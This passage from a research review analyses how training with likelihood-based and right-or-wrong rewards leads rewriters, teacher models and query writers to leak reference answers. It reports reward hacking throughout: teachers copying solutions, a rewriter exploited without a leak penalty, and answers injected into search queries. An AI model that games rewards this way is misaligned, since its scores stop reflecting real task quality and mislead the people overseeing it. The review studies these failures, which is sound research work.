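This beats the −0.51 from clarifying only if q is above 0.87. With a reward equal to the plain probability, the threshold would be 0.60. The logarithm penalizes confident errors heavily, so it discourages an unsure rewriter from guessing. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw a related effect in models trained on log-probability, which kept some probability on every plausible answer.

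This protection is uneven because the rewriter can still state answers to the questions it can easily solve and clarify the rest. It can also list several candidates, as the prompt compressor described earlier learned to do. Training can also raise q, gradually turning the rewriter into a solver, since the samples that state the right answer score highest in their group. Rewriters are also not always weaker than their readers during training. Zhou and colleagues trained their question rewriter only on readers of its own size or smaller.

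A long reference answer is harder to leak in full. A one-page plan cannot state a whole chapter of a novel, even if the rewriter has seen the chapter. It can still include names, events or phrases that make parts of the chapter easier to predict.

### How training finds leaks

Training often exploits errors in a reward, so that the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for gets worse. This failure is called reward over-optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between measured reward and actual quality grows predictably as optimization gets stronger.

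*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples was 43 points lower than before training, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

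*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a learned reward that happened to score apologies highly. The model being trained produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one type of learned reward failed within 200 steps every time, even though the researchers kept updating it.

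None of these cases involves a likelihood reward, and a flawed reward does not always cause this failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks outputs correctly. Errors cause harm when they favor the outputs that optimization selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that a reward has to be accurate among the highest-scoring outputs. This is a problem for a likelihood reward, because leaks are among its highest-scoring outputs.

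In the worked example, the likelihood reward can train the model to clarify until leaks appear, and then train it not to. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* shows that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a substitute reward improves the true one if the two are positively correlated. Let the true reward be 1 for a clarification and 0 for anything else, and let rewrites of the same kind have the same likelihood reward. The correlation between the two rewards is then +1 in a group of clarifications and useless rewrites, but −1 in a group of three clarifications and one leak.

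The rewriter could sample leaks during training even if they were rare. Cetin and colleagues trained for 125 steps with 1,024 outputs per step, or 128,000 outputs in total. A leak that occurred once in 1,000 outputs would have appeared about 128 times even without reinforcement, and each occurrence could have received a large advantage.

Training can gradually produce even a leak that is very rare at first. A rewrite that reveals the last digit of the answer, or an intermediate result, makes y somewhat more likely, so it scores higher than one that reveals neither. Likelihood rewards are attractive because they are dense, but this density also lets training reinforce partial leaks on the way to complete ones.

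### Why a KL penalty may not prevent leakage

The KL penalty might seem to contradict the fifth premise. Let β be its weight. The rewriter that best balances reward and penalty gives each text z a probability proportional to

π_ref(z) × exp( r(z) / β )

where π_ref(z) is the probability under the reference model. Cetin and colleagues set β to 0.04. With the reward gap of 0.49 from the worked example, the odds of leaking instead of clarifying grow by a factor of about 200,000. A leak that began at one rewrite in 10,000 would end up at roughly 95 percent. GRPO makes the penalty weaker still in this example, because dividing by the group's standard deviation widens the gap from 0.49 to 2.31.

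A much larger β would limit leaking, but it would also limit clarifying, since the penalty applies to any change in behavior. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this trade-off when they tried to stop a model's reasoning from getting shorter during training. A stronger KL penalty preserved its length but lowered performance.

The KL penalty can also be a poor measure of harm. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had fallen to 33 percent when the measured divergence was only about 0.007. When the rewriter is shown the answer, the reference model normally sees it too, so stating the answer may be fairly probable from the start. Cetin and colleagues also moved their reference model toward the current teacher every 32 steps, so the penalty weighs less on habits the teacher acquired earlier. After they removed a separate term meant to prevent it, a teacher learned to repeat the solutions even with the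 KL penalty active.

Other common penalties don't target leakage either. Cetin and colleagues penalize outputs that are too long or lack the required format, but an output that leaks the answer can easily be short and correctly formatted. A length penalty may encourage leaks, since an answer is often shorter than an explanation.

### Comparison with a right-or-wrong reward

A right-or-wrong reward gives the rewriter 1 if the reader's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the reader samples its answer, the reward in the worked example averages 0.60 for a clarification and 0.98 for the leak, so this reward also favors the leak. But training pushes the rewriter less toward leaking as the reader improves, because when every answer in a group is correct, the rewards are identical and produce no update.

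The next table shows the leak's average advantage in a group with three clarifications, when the reader samples one answer per rewrite.

| Probability of y after a clarification | Probability of y after the leak | Leak's advantage, likelihood reward | Leak's average advantage, right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.98 | +1.73 | +0.62 |
| 0.98 | 0.999 | +1.73 | +0.03 |

If the reader always writes its most probable answer instead of sampling, the preference disappears even in the first row. At a probability of 0.60, y is already the most probable answer, so all four rewrites receive a reward of 1.

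A right-or-wrong reward strongly favors leaking the answer when the reader usually fails without help. Zhou and colleagues used such a reward and still had to add a penalty for leaks. Their method also switches to a weaker reader whenever every rewrite of a question succeeds. This preserves the training signal but can restore the advantage of stating the answer.

The training algorithm also matters. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that sampling until a correct answer appears, then training on it, comes close to maximizing the logarithm of the success rate. Training a rewriter this way would put extra weight on questions the reader rarely gets right, where a stated answer helps most.

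For short answers, developers may lose little by replacing a likelihood reward with a right-or-wrong reward. *GeneralThinker* compared the two for a model that writes its own reasoning. Average accuracy on mathematics and science tests was 31.48 percent with the right-or-wrong reward and 31.49 percent with the likelihood reward. On general-knowledge tests, it was 34.56 percent with the right-or-wrong reward and 36.37 percent with the likelihood reward.

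## Rewriters that are shown the answer during training

In the most direct experiment on answer leakage, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI trained teacher models with a likelihood reward and then removed the part of the reward that discourages copying. These models, called Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, read a problem together with its written solution and produce an explanation that connects the two. The researchers then fine-tune a student model on the explanations, and the student has to solve new problems without being given their solutions. The teacher has the solution both during its own training and when it writes the student's training data.

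### The teacher's reward

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained on just under 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. The reference answer y was a full solution, often several paragraphs long. To score an explanation z, the researchers placed it where a student's own thinking would go, between the question x and the solution. A frozen student of the same size then gave a probability to each solution token. The first part of the reward is

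r_SS = average of log p_S(y_k | x, z, earlier solution tokens) + α × minimum of the same quantity

The average and the minimum are taken over the tokens of the solution. The minimum comes from the token to which the student assigns the lowest probability, so a single unexplained step still counts in a long solution.

The second part compares the teacher with a student that has seen only the question. At each position t in the explanation, both models have a probability distribution over the next token, and the divergence between them is

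D_t = KL( π_T(· | x, y, z so far) ‖ p_S(· | x, z so far) )

r_KL = average of D_t + α × maximum of D_t

The complete reward is

r = r_SS − λ × r_KL

with λ = 3 and α = 0.01. Cetin and colleagues chose these values to give the parts roughly equal size on the teacher's first outputs.

D_t is large where the teacher, which is given the solution, assigns high probability to text that is unlikely under the student. The usual KL penalty in GRPO does not penalize this because its reference model is also given the solution. Unlike some penalties for AI tutors, the D_t term does not check whether the text contains the answer.

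Suppose the student, given only the question, assigns the solution tokens an average log-probability of −0.50. If the teacher copies the solution with near certainty, D_t equals minus the student's log-probability for each copied token, so it averages about 0.50. The rewards below use invented but plausible values for a step-by-step explanation and omit the small α terms.

| Explanation | Average log-probability of the solution | Average D_t | Reward if λ = 0 | Reward if λ = 3 |
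|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the solution | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −1.52 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.15 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Likelihood alone favors the copy, and the KL term reverses the order.

Cetin and colleagues designed the reward by intuition, but *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives one of the same form from variational inference, a standard method in statistics. For any teacher q,

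log p(y | x) ≥ average over z from q of log p(y | x, z) − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x) )

The left side describes how likely the student is to reach the solution unaided, counting every line of thought it might produce first. The right side is highest when the teacher writes each explanation with a probability proportional to

p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the student would generate z on its own, and the second is the probability that it would generate the solution given z. If z copies the solution, the second factor is high but the first is very low. Sakana's reward differs from this ideal by averaging over tokens instead of summing, and by weighting the divergence by 3.

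### The teacher without the KL term

Cetin and colleagues trained another teacher with λ set to 0 and everything else unchanged. Its explanations became much shorter, and it learned to repeat the solutions. One published example is about a program that computes how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages double-sided. Its thinking section is a copy of the solution, including the section headings and code, and the solution itself comes after it.

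The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each teacher's explanations. They compared these models with a version of the same model that Bespoke Labs had fine-tuned on edited reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The table shows percent accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

| Student's training data | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
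|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher without the KL term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Teacher without the minimum and maximum terms | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

The student did worse after training with the copying teacher than before. Most of the evidence comes from MATH 500, where it solved 52 fewer problems. The drop was only one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and three out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. The gap between the full reward and the reward without the KL term is large on all three tests. The experiment compares only λ = 0 and λ = 3, so it does not show how small the KL weight can get before copying starts.

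### Why the student got worse

The student has a different job during the teacher's training than it has afterwards. While the teacher trains, the student only reads the explanation. Later, it has to write one. The probability that it writes both z and y splits into two parts:

log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

The likelihood reward measures only the second part. If z is a copy of the solution, the second part is close to its maximum, but producing z is as hard as solving the original problem. Fine-tuning on such texts trains the student to begin its thinking with a finished solution and then repeat it. On a new problem, it would probably start with a wrong solution and repeat that, because it hasn't learned how to search for the right one.

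A simpler possible explanation is that the copied texts were short and trained the student to produce too little reasoning. Sakana's ablation does not separate the two explanations.

Cetin and colleagues also found evidence supporting the full reward as a measure of ordinary explanations. Before any reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for every problem and ranked them by reward. They trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all those ranked second, and so on. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89. The result is weaker evidence about explanations that training has pushed toward a high reward, and the experiment did not test the likelihood part alone.

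### What the KL term still lets through

A complete explanation normally contains the answer, and the student scores the solution only after reading the whole explanation. The likelihood term is therefore nearly the same whether the answer comes first or last. Only the KL term penalizes stating the answer before deriving it, and the penalty can be small.

Suppose a 1,000-token explanation opens with the answer, a single token to which the student assigns probability 0.10. If the teacher assigns it probability 1, D_t is 2.30 for that token. This raises the average by 0.0023, which adds 0.007 to the penalty after multiplication by 3. The maximum term adds up to another 0.069, or nothing if another token has a higher D_t. In the earlier example, the penalty for copying the whole solution was 1.50.

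The sentences that follow may add hardly any penalty. The student's distribution depends on everything earlier in the explanation, so once the answer appears, the student assigns more probability to an argument that leads to it. If the problem is multiple choice, even the first statement of the answer adds only a small penalty. A student that spreads its probability evenly over five options gives the right letter a probability of 0.20, which limits D_t to 1.61.

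Padding an explanation dilutes the average further. When Cetin and colleagues removed the minimum and maximum terms by setting α to 0, the teacher's explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and filled with repeated checks. The researchers attribute this to the teacher reducing the weight of hard steps in the average. With the full reward, the explanations were 39 percent longer than DeepSeek-R1's.

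So the term works well against wholesale copying but only weakly against an explanation that states the answer and then justifies it. Cetin and colleagues judged their teachers by student accuracy, which does not show how often the successful teacher wrote such explanations.

### Reasoning written toward a known answer

Developers asked models to explain known answers well before they trained teachers with likelihood rewards. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. A model tries to solve a set of problems, and the developers keep the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. For the problems it fails, they give it the answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there, which is called rationalization. They then train the model on both sets of reasoning. The only check on the reasoning is whether it ends in the correct answer, which a model that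 has just read the answer can easily pass.

The July 2026 study *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* measured how much this reduces accuracy. It used prompting and fine-tuning, with no likelihood reward. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for the same mathematics problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and the other adding the answer and asking for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct result, and fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the reasoning from each prompt. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

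| Test | Student of answer-blind reasoning | Student of answer-shown reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 37.6 | 40.2 |
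| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 54.8 | 54.0 |

For the programming test, the researchers repeated the procedure with programming problems, showing the model a reference program instead of an answer. The losses appear where the student has to derive something. There was no loss on the easiest level of MATH-500 and a loss of about 20 points on the two hardest levels. The differences on the multiple-choice tests are within noise.

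The shorter length of the answer-shown reasoning does not explain the damage. The researchers cut each answer-blind text to the length of its answer-shown counterpart and trained a third student on the shortened texts. That student scored 95.0 on MATH-500. This makes brevity a less likely explanation for Sakana's result too, although the copied solutions there were a more extreme case.

The researchers traced the harm to reasoning that states the answer early. They call a text "answer-first" if the answer appears within the first 20 percent of the thinking. Of the answer-shown training texts, 47.4 percent were answer-first, compared with 26.6 percent of the answer-blind ones. The difference carried over to the student models, which were not shown answers during the test. On MATH-500, the answer-shown student stated its own final answer early in 48.7 percent of its outputs, compared with 36.5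 percent for the answer-blind student and 38.7 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

That 12-point gap overstates the change in habit because the student shown the answer also wrote 29 percent more, so a fifth of its text had more room for the answer to appear. When the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead of a fifth of the text, the gap on problems both students solved was between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

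Better evidence comes from editing the training texts. The researchers trained a student on only the 438 answer-first texts from the answer-shown set, and it scored 64.2 on MATH-500. When they deleted the one line in each text that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4 percent of the text, and trained again, the score rose to 88.8. Training on answer-blind reasoning for the same problems gave 94.0. An early answer can therefore lower the student's score substantially even when the rest of the text reads like ordinary reasoning, and the KL term penalizes such text only lightly.

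Showing the model the answer did little damage by itself. When the prompt contained the answer but told the model to derive it first and state it only at the end, the student scored 90.7. With two instructions that were more neutral, the student scored 93.7 and 94.3. Most of the harm came from asking for reasoning that reaches the answer. A likelihood reward may have a similar effect on a teacher, since it favors any text that makes the known solution probable, but nobody has run the same comparison with a trained teacher.

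The size of the effect also depends on the model. Across eight models, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. The loss tended to be larger for models whose rate of stating the answer early rose more when they could see it (correlation 0.96).

Sakana's students, by contrast, improved after training on explanations by a teacher that saw the solutions. The difference is partly due to where the students started. Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2 on MATH-500 and had little to gain. A weaker model in the 2026 study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rose from 79.6 to 82.4 with answer-shown reasoning, but to 89.7 with answer-blind reasoning. Training on answer-shown reasoning can therefore improve a student and still leave it worse than training on answer-blind reasoning would.

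Withholding the solutions may not be an option if the teacher cannot solve the problems itself. Cetin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher the usual way, rewarding it for solving problems without seeing the solutions. They fine-tuned students on each teacher's unedited output, then gave all the students the same reinforcement learning. Students averaged 50.5 when their teacher had seen the solutions and 38.6 when it had not. The 2026 study does not cover this situation, because all 935 of its problems were ones the model had solved unaided.

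A replication of STaR in the same study used answer-blind reasoning for problems Qwen3-8B solved and answer-shown reasoning for those it failed. Adding the answer-shown reasoning lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2, even though it covered problems that were otherwise missing. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the loss was 1.5 points. Together, the results favor answer-blind reasoning whenever the model can solve enough of the problems. When a weak teacher faces hard problems, showing it the solution can still help if something limits copying.

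### Scoring reasoning that was written without the answer

Another group of methods uses the likelihood of the reference answer but keeps that answer out of the writer's prompt. VeriFree, the method from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, cuts the model's text just before the final answer, inserts the reference answer and has the same model compute that answer's probability. *GeneralThinker* does this too, with the log-probability as the reward. In both methods, the model is both rewriter and reader. If its reasoning states an answer it has worked out, nothing has leaked, because no separate reader was supposed to work out the answer.

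The reference answer still affects the weights. For each piece of reasoning z, VeriFree's update is, before the group comparison,

p(y | x, z) × [ gradient of log p(z | x) + gradient of log p(y | x, z) ]

The first gradient makes useful reasoning more likely. The second trains the model to give the reference answer after that reasoning. The related methods JLB and LaTRO apply the second gradient at full strength however poor the reasoning is. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the correct answer is 6, they still train the model to write 6. VeriFree multiplies the second gradient by p(y | x, z), on the suspicion that full-strength training teaches a mismatch between reasoning and answer. The danger may be modest in practice. The log-probability reward in the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues also applies the second gradient at full strength, and it did about as well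 as VeriFree on competition mathematics when the models always chose their most probable token (56.8 against 56.5 percent for one model, and 43.3 against 44.2 for another).

*GeneralThinker* also uses the answer in a second way, to decide which tokens of the reasoning deserve credit. After the model has written its reasoning, it rereads the text with the answer in the prompt. Each token z_t receives the score

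c_t = log π(z_t | x, y, z so far) − log π_ref(z_t | x, z so far)

A token gets a high score if putting the answer in the prompt makes the token more likely. Cetin and colleagues at Sakana use almost the same comparison in their KL term, but they subtract it from the reward, while *GeneralThinker* gives extra credit for it. If the reasoning contains an early guess of "14", and that token has a probability of 0.90 with the answer in the prompt and 0.10 without it, the token's score is +2.20.

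The training program keeps this from dominating by standardizing the scores within each response, clipping extreme values and letting the scores change a token's advantage by at most 10 percent. Without the clipping and the 10 percent limit, average accuracy on general-knowledge tests fell from 36.4 to 34.3 percent. With them, it rose to 37.0, and the average on mathematics and science rose from 31.5 to 34.0. More than half of the mathematics and science gain comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which the model solved four more problems. *GeneralThinker* lists answer-revealing cues among the things its token scores might reward by mistake, but it measures accuracy and training stability, not how early the reasoning states an answer.

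A likelihood reward can fail even when the model has no answer to copy. *NOVER* (2025) rewards reasoning based on the perplexity of the reference answer. Training the simplest version produced either long, garbled text or almost no reasoning, sometimes just a keyword naming the problem's subject. The researchers attribute this to keeping the scoring model fixed while the model in training changed. The formula may have contributed to the long outputs, since it divides the answer's average log-probability by 1 + log(length of the reasoning). For an average log-probability of −1, lengthening the reasoning from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the adjusted perplexity from 1.20 to 1.13, even if the added text is useless. Updating the scoring model every 100 steps and adding a reward for short, effective reasoning made training stable.

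Another example is the shrinking reasoning that Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw with long answers. On mathematical proofs, one model's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting.

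## Rewriters that see only the question

A rewriter that never sees the reference answer y can still leak it, either by solving the problem or by remembering the answer. The closest tests come from Zhou and colleagues, who trained a question rewriter with and without a penalty for leaks, and from two studies of models that write search queries. None of these systems uses a likelihood reward, so they are better evidence of where a rewriter that doesn't see y gets its answers than of how strongly a likelihood reward would encourage it to pass them on.

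### A question rewriter with and without a leak penalty

Zhou and colleagues built ReQueR by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 6,144 example rewrites, produced with help from DeepSeek-R1, and then training it with GRPO on 2,048 mathematics problems. The examples mainly taught the output format. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since a version trained without the examples averaged 67.7 percent across six tests and three readers, compared with 68.0 percent for the full version and 65.0 percent without a rewriter.

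ReQueR writes eight versions of each training problem. A frozen reader tries to solve each version without seeing the original, and a program checks the reader's final answer against y. The three readers have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and every problem starts with the middle one. A problem moves to a larger reader if all eight attempts fail and to a smaller one if all eight succeed.

This setup gives ReQueR two ways to get an answer. It can solve the problem in the reasoning it writes before each rewrite, which the reader does not see. It can also memorize answers, because training goes through the same 2,048 problems six times and grades 48 rewrites of each.

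The main reward depends only on whether the reader answers correctly. The training program subtracts 1 if the rewrite cuts the perplexity of y under a separate judge model to less than a fifth of its original value.

| | Reader answers correctly | Reader answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Judge does not flag the rewrite | 1 | 0 |
| Judge flags the rewrite as a leak | 0 | −1 |

A flagged rewrite can never earn more than an unflagged one, so leaking pays only when the judge misses it.

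When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty, accuracy on validation problems rose sharply early in training and then declined. They interpret the decline as reward hacking. The next table shows final accuracy in percent and includes a version of ReQueR that did not switch between readers.

| Reader | Test | No rewriter | Full ReQueR | No leak penalty | No switching of readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
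| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500 | 49.05 | 54.40 | 53.78 | 52.12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-Plus | 45.28 | 61.57 | 59.42 | 54.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 46.12 | 54.00 | 53.28 | 48.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Plus | 67.24 | 71.76 | 70.05 | 68.32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 76.68 | 83.00 | 81.15 | 78.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GSM-Plus | 81.75 | 85.43 | 83.82 | 82.95 |

Removing the penalty lowered scores by between 0.62 and 2.15 points, but the resulting rewriter still helped in all six comparisons. This falls well short of the "catastrophic failure" in new settings that Zhou and colleagues warn of in their introduction. Removing reader switching lowered scores more every time.

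The losses are also no larger than the differences among rewriters trained with the penalty. Zhou and colleagues trained four such rewriters, each with a different threshold for flagging a leak. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, their average accuracy over five tests ranged from 69.3 to 71.4 percent and did not rise or fall steadily with the threshold. All six comparisons in the table go in the same direction, but they presumably use the same two trained rewriters, so they are not independent.

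### Whether the unpenalized rewriter leaked

Falling validation accuracy alone does not show that a rewriter is leaking answers. If ReQueR had learned to solve problems and state the results, it should have done so on validation problems too, raising accuracy wherever its answers were right. A decline fits better with memorization, because a rewriter that has learned to state the answers to its training problems may also state answers to new problems and get them wrong.

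The decline could also come from an exploit unrelated to answers. *SAGE* (2025) reports that rewriters with a search-based reward learned to copy the original query, because a strong search engine already gave it a high score. In *CoRe* (2026), a rewriter for video search learned to append clauses naming several things the user might want. These clauses raised the reward because the model that scored relevance mildly favored shared words. The scoring program also cut off long rewrites before scoring them, so text beyond the limit did not lower the reward.

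The smallest reader's score gives a rough check on how often the unpenalized ReQueR included correct answers in its rewrites. Qwen3-1.7B scores 64.2 percent on MATH-500 without help, so a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family can probably solve well over half of the problems. If the rewriter had regularly included those answers, the 0.6-billion-parameter reader could have copied them and scored above 60 percent. It scored 53.78 percent, so either the rewriter seldom included correct answers to new problems or the reader seldom used them.

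Zhou and colleagues don't report how many rewrites leaked, with or without the penalty, but they sorted the full version's failures on MATH-500 by hand. In 85.2 percent of them, the rewrite was sound but the reader could not solve the problem. Another 10.9 percent involved diagrams, and 3.9 percent had poor rewrites. None of the categories covers a wrong answer that the rewriter passed on, which suggests this was rare, but reviewing failures cannot reveal leaks that led to correct answers.

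Such a count would be useful for another reason. Zhou and colleagues present ReQueR's success with much larger readers as evidence that it brings out abilities those readers already have. But size is a poor guide to ability here because the larger readers belong to older model families. On MATH-500 without a rewriter, Qwen3-8B scores 83.4 percent and Qwen2.5-72B scores 76.2, while Qwen3-1.7B, at 64.2, nearly matches Llama-3.1-70B, at 64.6. The rewriter may therefore be better at these problems than the 70-billion-parameter reader, and perhaps as good as the 72-billion-parameter one.

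With ReQueR, those two readers' scores rose to 72.0 and 83.0 percent. Some of that gain could come from the rewriter partly solving the problems for them. To help test this, the rewriter could answer the problems directly, with the same reasoning budget, and its accuracy could be compared with theirs. Zhou and colleagues compare ReQueR only with other ways of changing the reader's prompt.

### What carries over to a likelihood reward

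A rewriter also has the opportunity to leak under a likelihood reward, but the effect may differ in size because that reward scores both leaks and wrong guesses differently, as explained earlier.

ReQueR's penalty is harder to transfer because it treats a large rise in the likelihood of y as a sign of leakage, and a likelihood reward encourages that same rise. If the same model served as reader and judge, the rewriter's reward would increase as the perplexity of y fell, up to a fivefold reduction (a gain of 1.61 in log-probability per token), and would then drop by one point. The combined reward would thus limit how much a rewrite can help, whether or not it leaks the answer.

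### Remembered facts in untrained query expansion

A rewriter can add answers from memory before any reward encourages it to. The evidence comes from query expansion, in which a language model writes a passage to aid a search. The passage is meant to help when a question and the document that answers it use different words. Two widely used methods, HyDE and Query2doc, generate such passages without training the model for the task.

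The methods search differently. Query2doc joins the passage to several copies of the original query and searches with BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. HyDE uses a second model to turn the query and the passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and then looks for documents whose embeddings are similar to the average of the two.

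Both methods assume that the passage can get facts wrong and still resemble the right document. Yoon and colleagues suspected that the model was instead recalling the facts. In one of their examples, the claim is that US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg fought cancer for decades before her death in September 2020. The model's passage gave the years of several diagnoses and the exact date of her death, and the reference evidence contained some of the same details.

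To measure this, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether each sentence of a passage followed from the reference evidence, and they counted a claim as matched if at least one sentence did. The highest match rate given earlier, 83.5 percent, came from GPT-4o-mini using HyDE on FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia. The lowest came from Gemini 1.5 Flash using HyDE on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

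These rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. If a claim is true, the reference evidence normally supports it, so a sentence that paraphrases the claim also follows from the evidence. Yoon and colleagues removed sentences that were almost identical to the claim, but that filter lets looser paraphrases through. In the Ginsburg example, both the evidence and the claim mention that she was a Supreme Court justice, so a model could repeat this without knowing anything about her.

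Two of the researchers read 1,000 passages and found matches in 50.8 percent for Query2doc and 59.6 percent for HyDE, close to the automatic rates. This manual check does not settle the question, because they were instructed to check whether a passage contained all or part of any piece of evidence, and a paraphrase of the claim can also meet that criterion.

### Whether expansion helps only when the model knows the answer

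Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion improved results consistently only for matched claims. On FEVER without expansion, Contriever, the embedding model that HyDE builds on, found 26.8 percent of the reference evidence in its top five results. HyDE with GPT-4o-mini found 37.3 percent overall, with 40.0 percent for matched claims and 23.4 percent for unmatched ones, so expansion appears to have hurt retrieval for unmatched claims.

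However, the matched claims may simply be easier to search for. Yoon and colleagues did not report separate scores for the two groups without expansion, and much depends on those missing scores. Since 83.5 percent of the claims matched, assuming a no-expansion score for the unmatched claims also determines the score for the matched ones.

| Assumed score without expansion, unmatched claims | Implied score without expansion, matched claims | Change for matched claims | Change for unmatched claims |
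|---|---|---|---|
| 26.8 | 26.8 | +13.2 | −3.4 |
| 20.0 | 28.1 | +11.9 | +3.4 |
| 12.9 | 29.5 | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| 0 | 32.1 | +7.9 | +23.4 |

The matched claims gained at least 7.9 points under every assumption, so expansion did help them. The unmatched claims could have lost a little or gained a lot. If Contriever alone found 12.9 percent of the evidence for the unmatched claims, expansion helped both groups equally.

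The SciFact results are even less conclusive. With Query2doc and GPT-4o-mini, only 52.8 percent of the claims matched, and the published scores are consistent with no gain for those claims.

The results for other models also weaken the conclusion. With HyDE on FEVER, four of the seven models scored higher on unmatched claims (27.5 to 30.4 percent) than Contriever without expansion scored on all claims (26.8 percent). If unmatched claims are harder than average, the true improvement was larger. With Query2doc, however, all seven models scored below plain BM25 on the unmatched claims.

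Yoon and colleagues do not claim to have shown that exposure to particular training documents caused the matches, and they suggest testing models on new or invented facts. The figures show only that untrained models often write passages that overlap with the evidence, and that searches using those passages improve on FEVER. The figures don't show that recall is the only reason expansion works.

### Training a model to search with its own guesses

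In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a query writer with reinforcement learning, then tested the effect of deleting the answers from its queries. This is a better control because it compares two versions of the same query, which holds the question's difficulty fixed.

The rewriter, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, received a question and wrote a query for BM25, which searched 21 million short passages from Wikipedia. The search engine took the place of the reader, and the reward depended on the rank of the first passage that contained an accepted answer.

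| Rank of the first passage with an accepted answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 to 20 | 4.0 |
| 21 to 50 | 2.0 |
| 51 to 100 | 1.0 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,001 to 3,000 | 0.1 |
| Lower, or not found | −3.5 |

Because BM25 matches words, the most direct way to find a passage containing the answer is to put the answer in the query. The passage doesn't have to be relevant. For example, one training dataset includes a question about which number in the Star Trek series *The Wrath of Khan* was, and the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two", so any passage containing the word "two" would satisfy the reward.

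This reward also makes guessing cheap. One published question asks for another term for "pivot mounting". The accepted answer is "trunnion", and with the original question as the query, the first passage containing that word appears at rank 28, which earns 2.0. Suppose that adding the correct answer would bring such a passage into the top five, while a wrong guess would push it down to rank 800. If the model guesses correctly with probability q, guessing earns an average of

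q × 5.0 + (1 − q) × 0.5

This is more than 2.0 when q is above one third. In the earlier example with a log-probability reward, guessing was worthwhile only when q was above 0.87. When the original question already retrieves a suitable passage in the top five, guessing cannot increase the reward and may reduce it.

In this case, DeepRetrieval searched for "The alternative term for the pivot mounting, which is the pivot mounting". It repeated words from the question where the answer would naturally go, instead of guessing.

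Jiang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the queries that contained answers. It looked for text that matched an accepted answer and that nobody could have derived from the question alone. It then rewrote the query without that text, and the researchers ran the search again. They call the insertion of answers "knowledge injection" and report different rates for it in the main text and the appendix, without explaining the discrepancy. All figures in the table are percentages, and the search scores give the share of questions with an accepted answer in the top five passages.

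| Dataset | Search score, original question | Search score, DeepRetrieval | Queries with injected answers, main text | Queries with injected answers, appendix | Effect of deleting the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.8 | 57.5 | 22.1 | 33.4 | Performance stayed relatively strong |
| TriviaQA | 66.3 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 56.9 | Performance dropped significantly |
| SQuAD | 57.4 | 59.4 | 4.6 | 10.5 | Little change |

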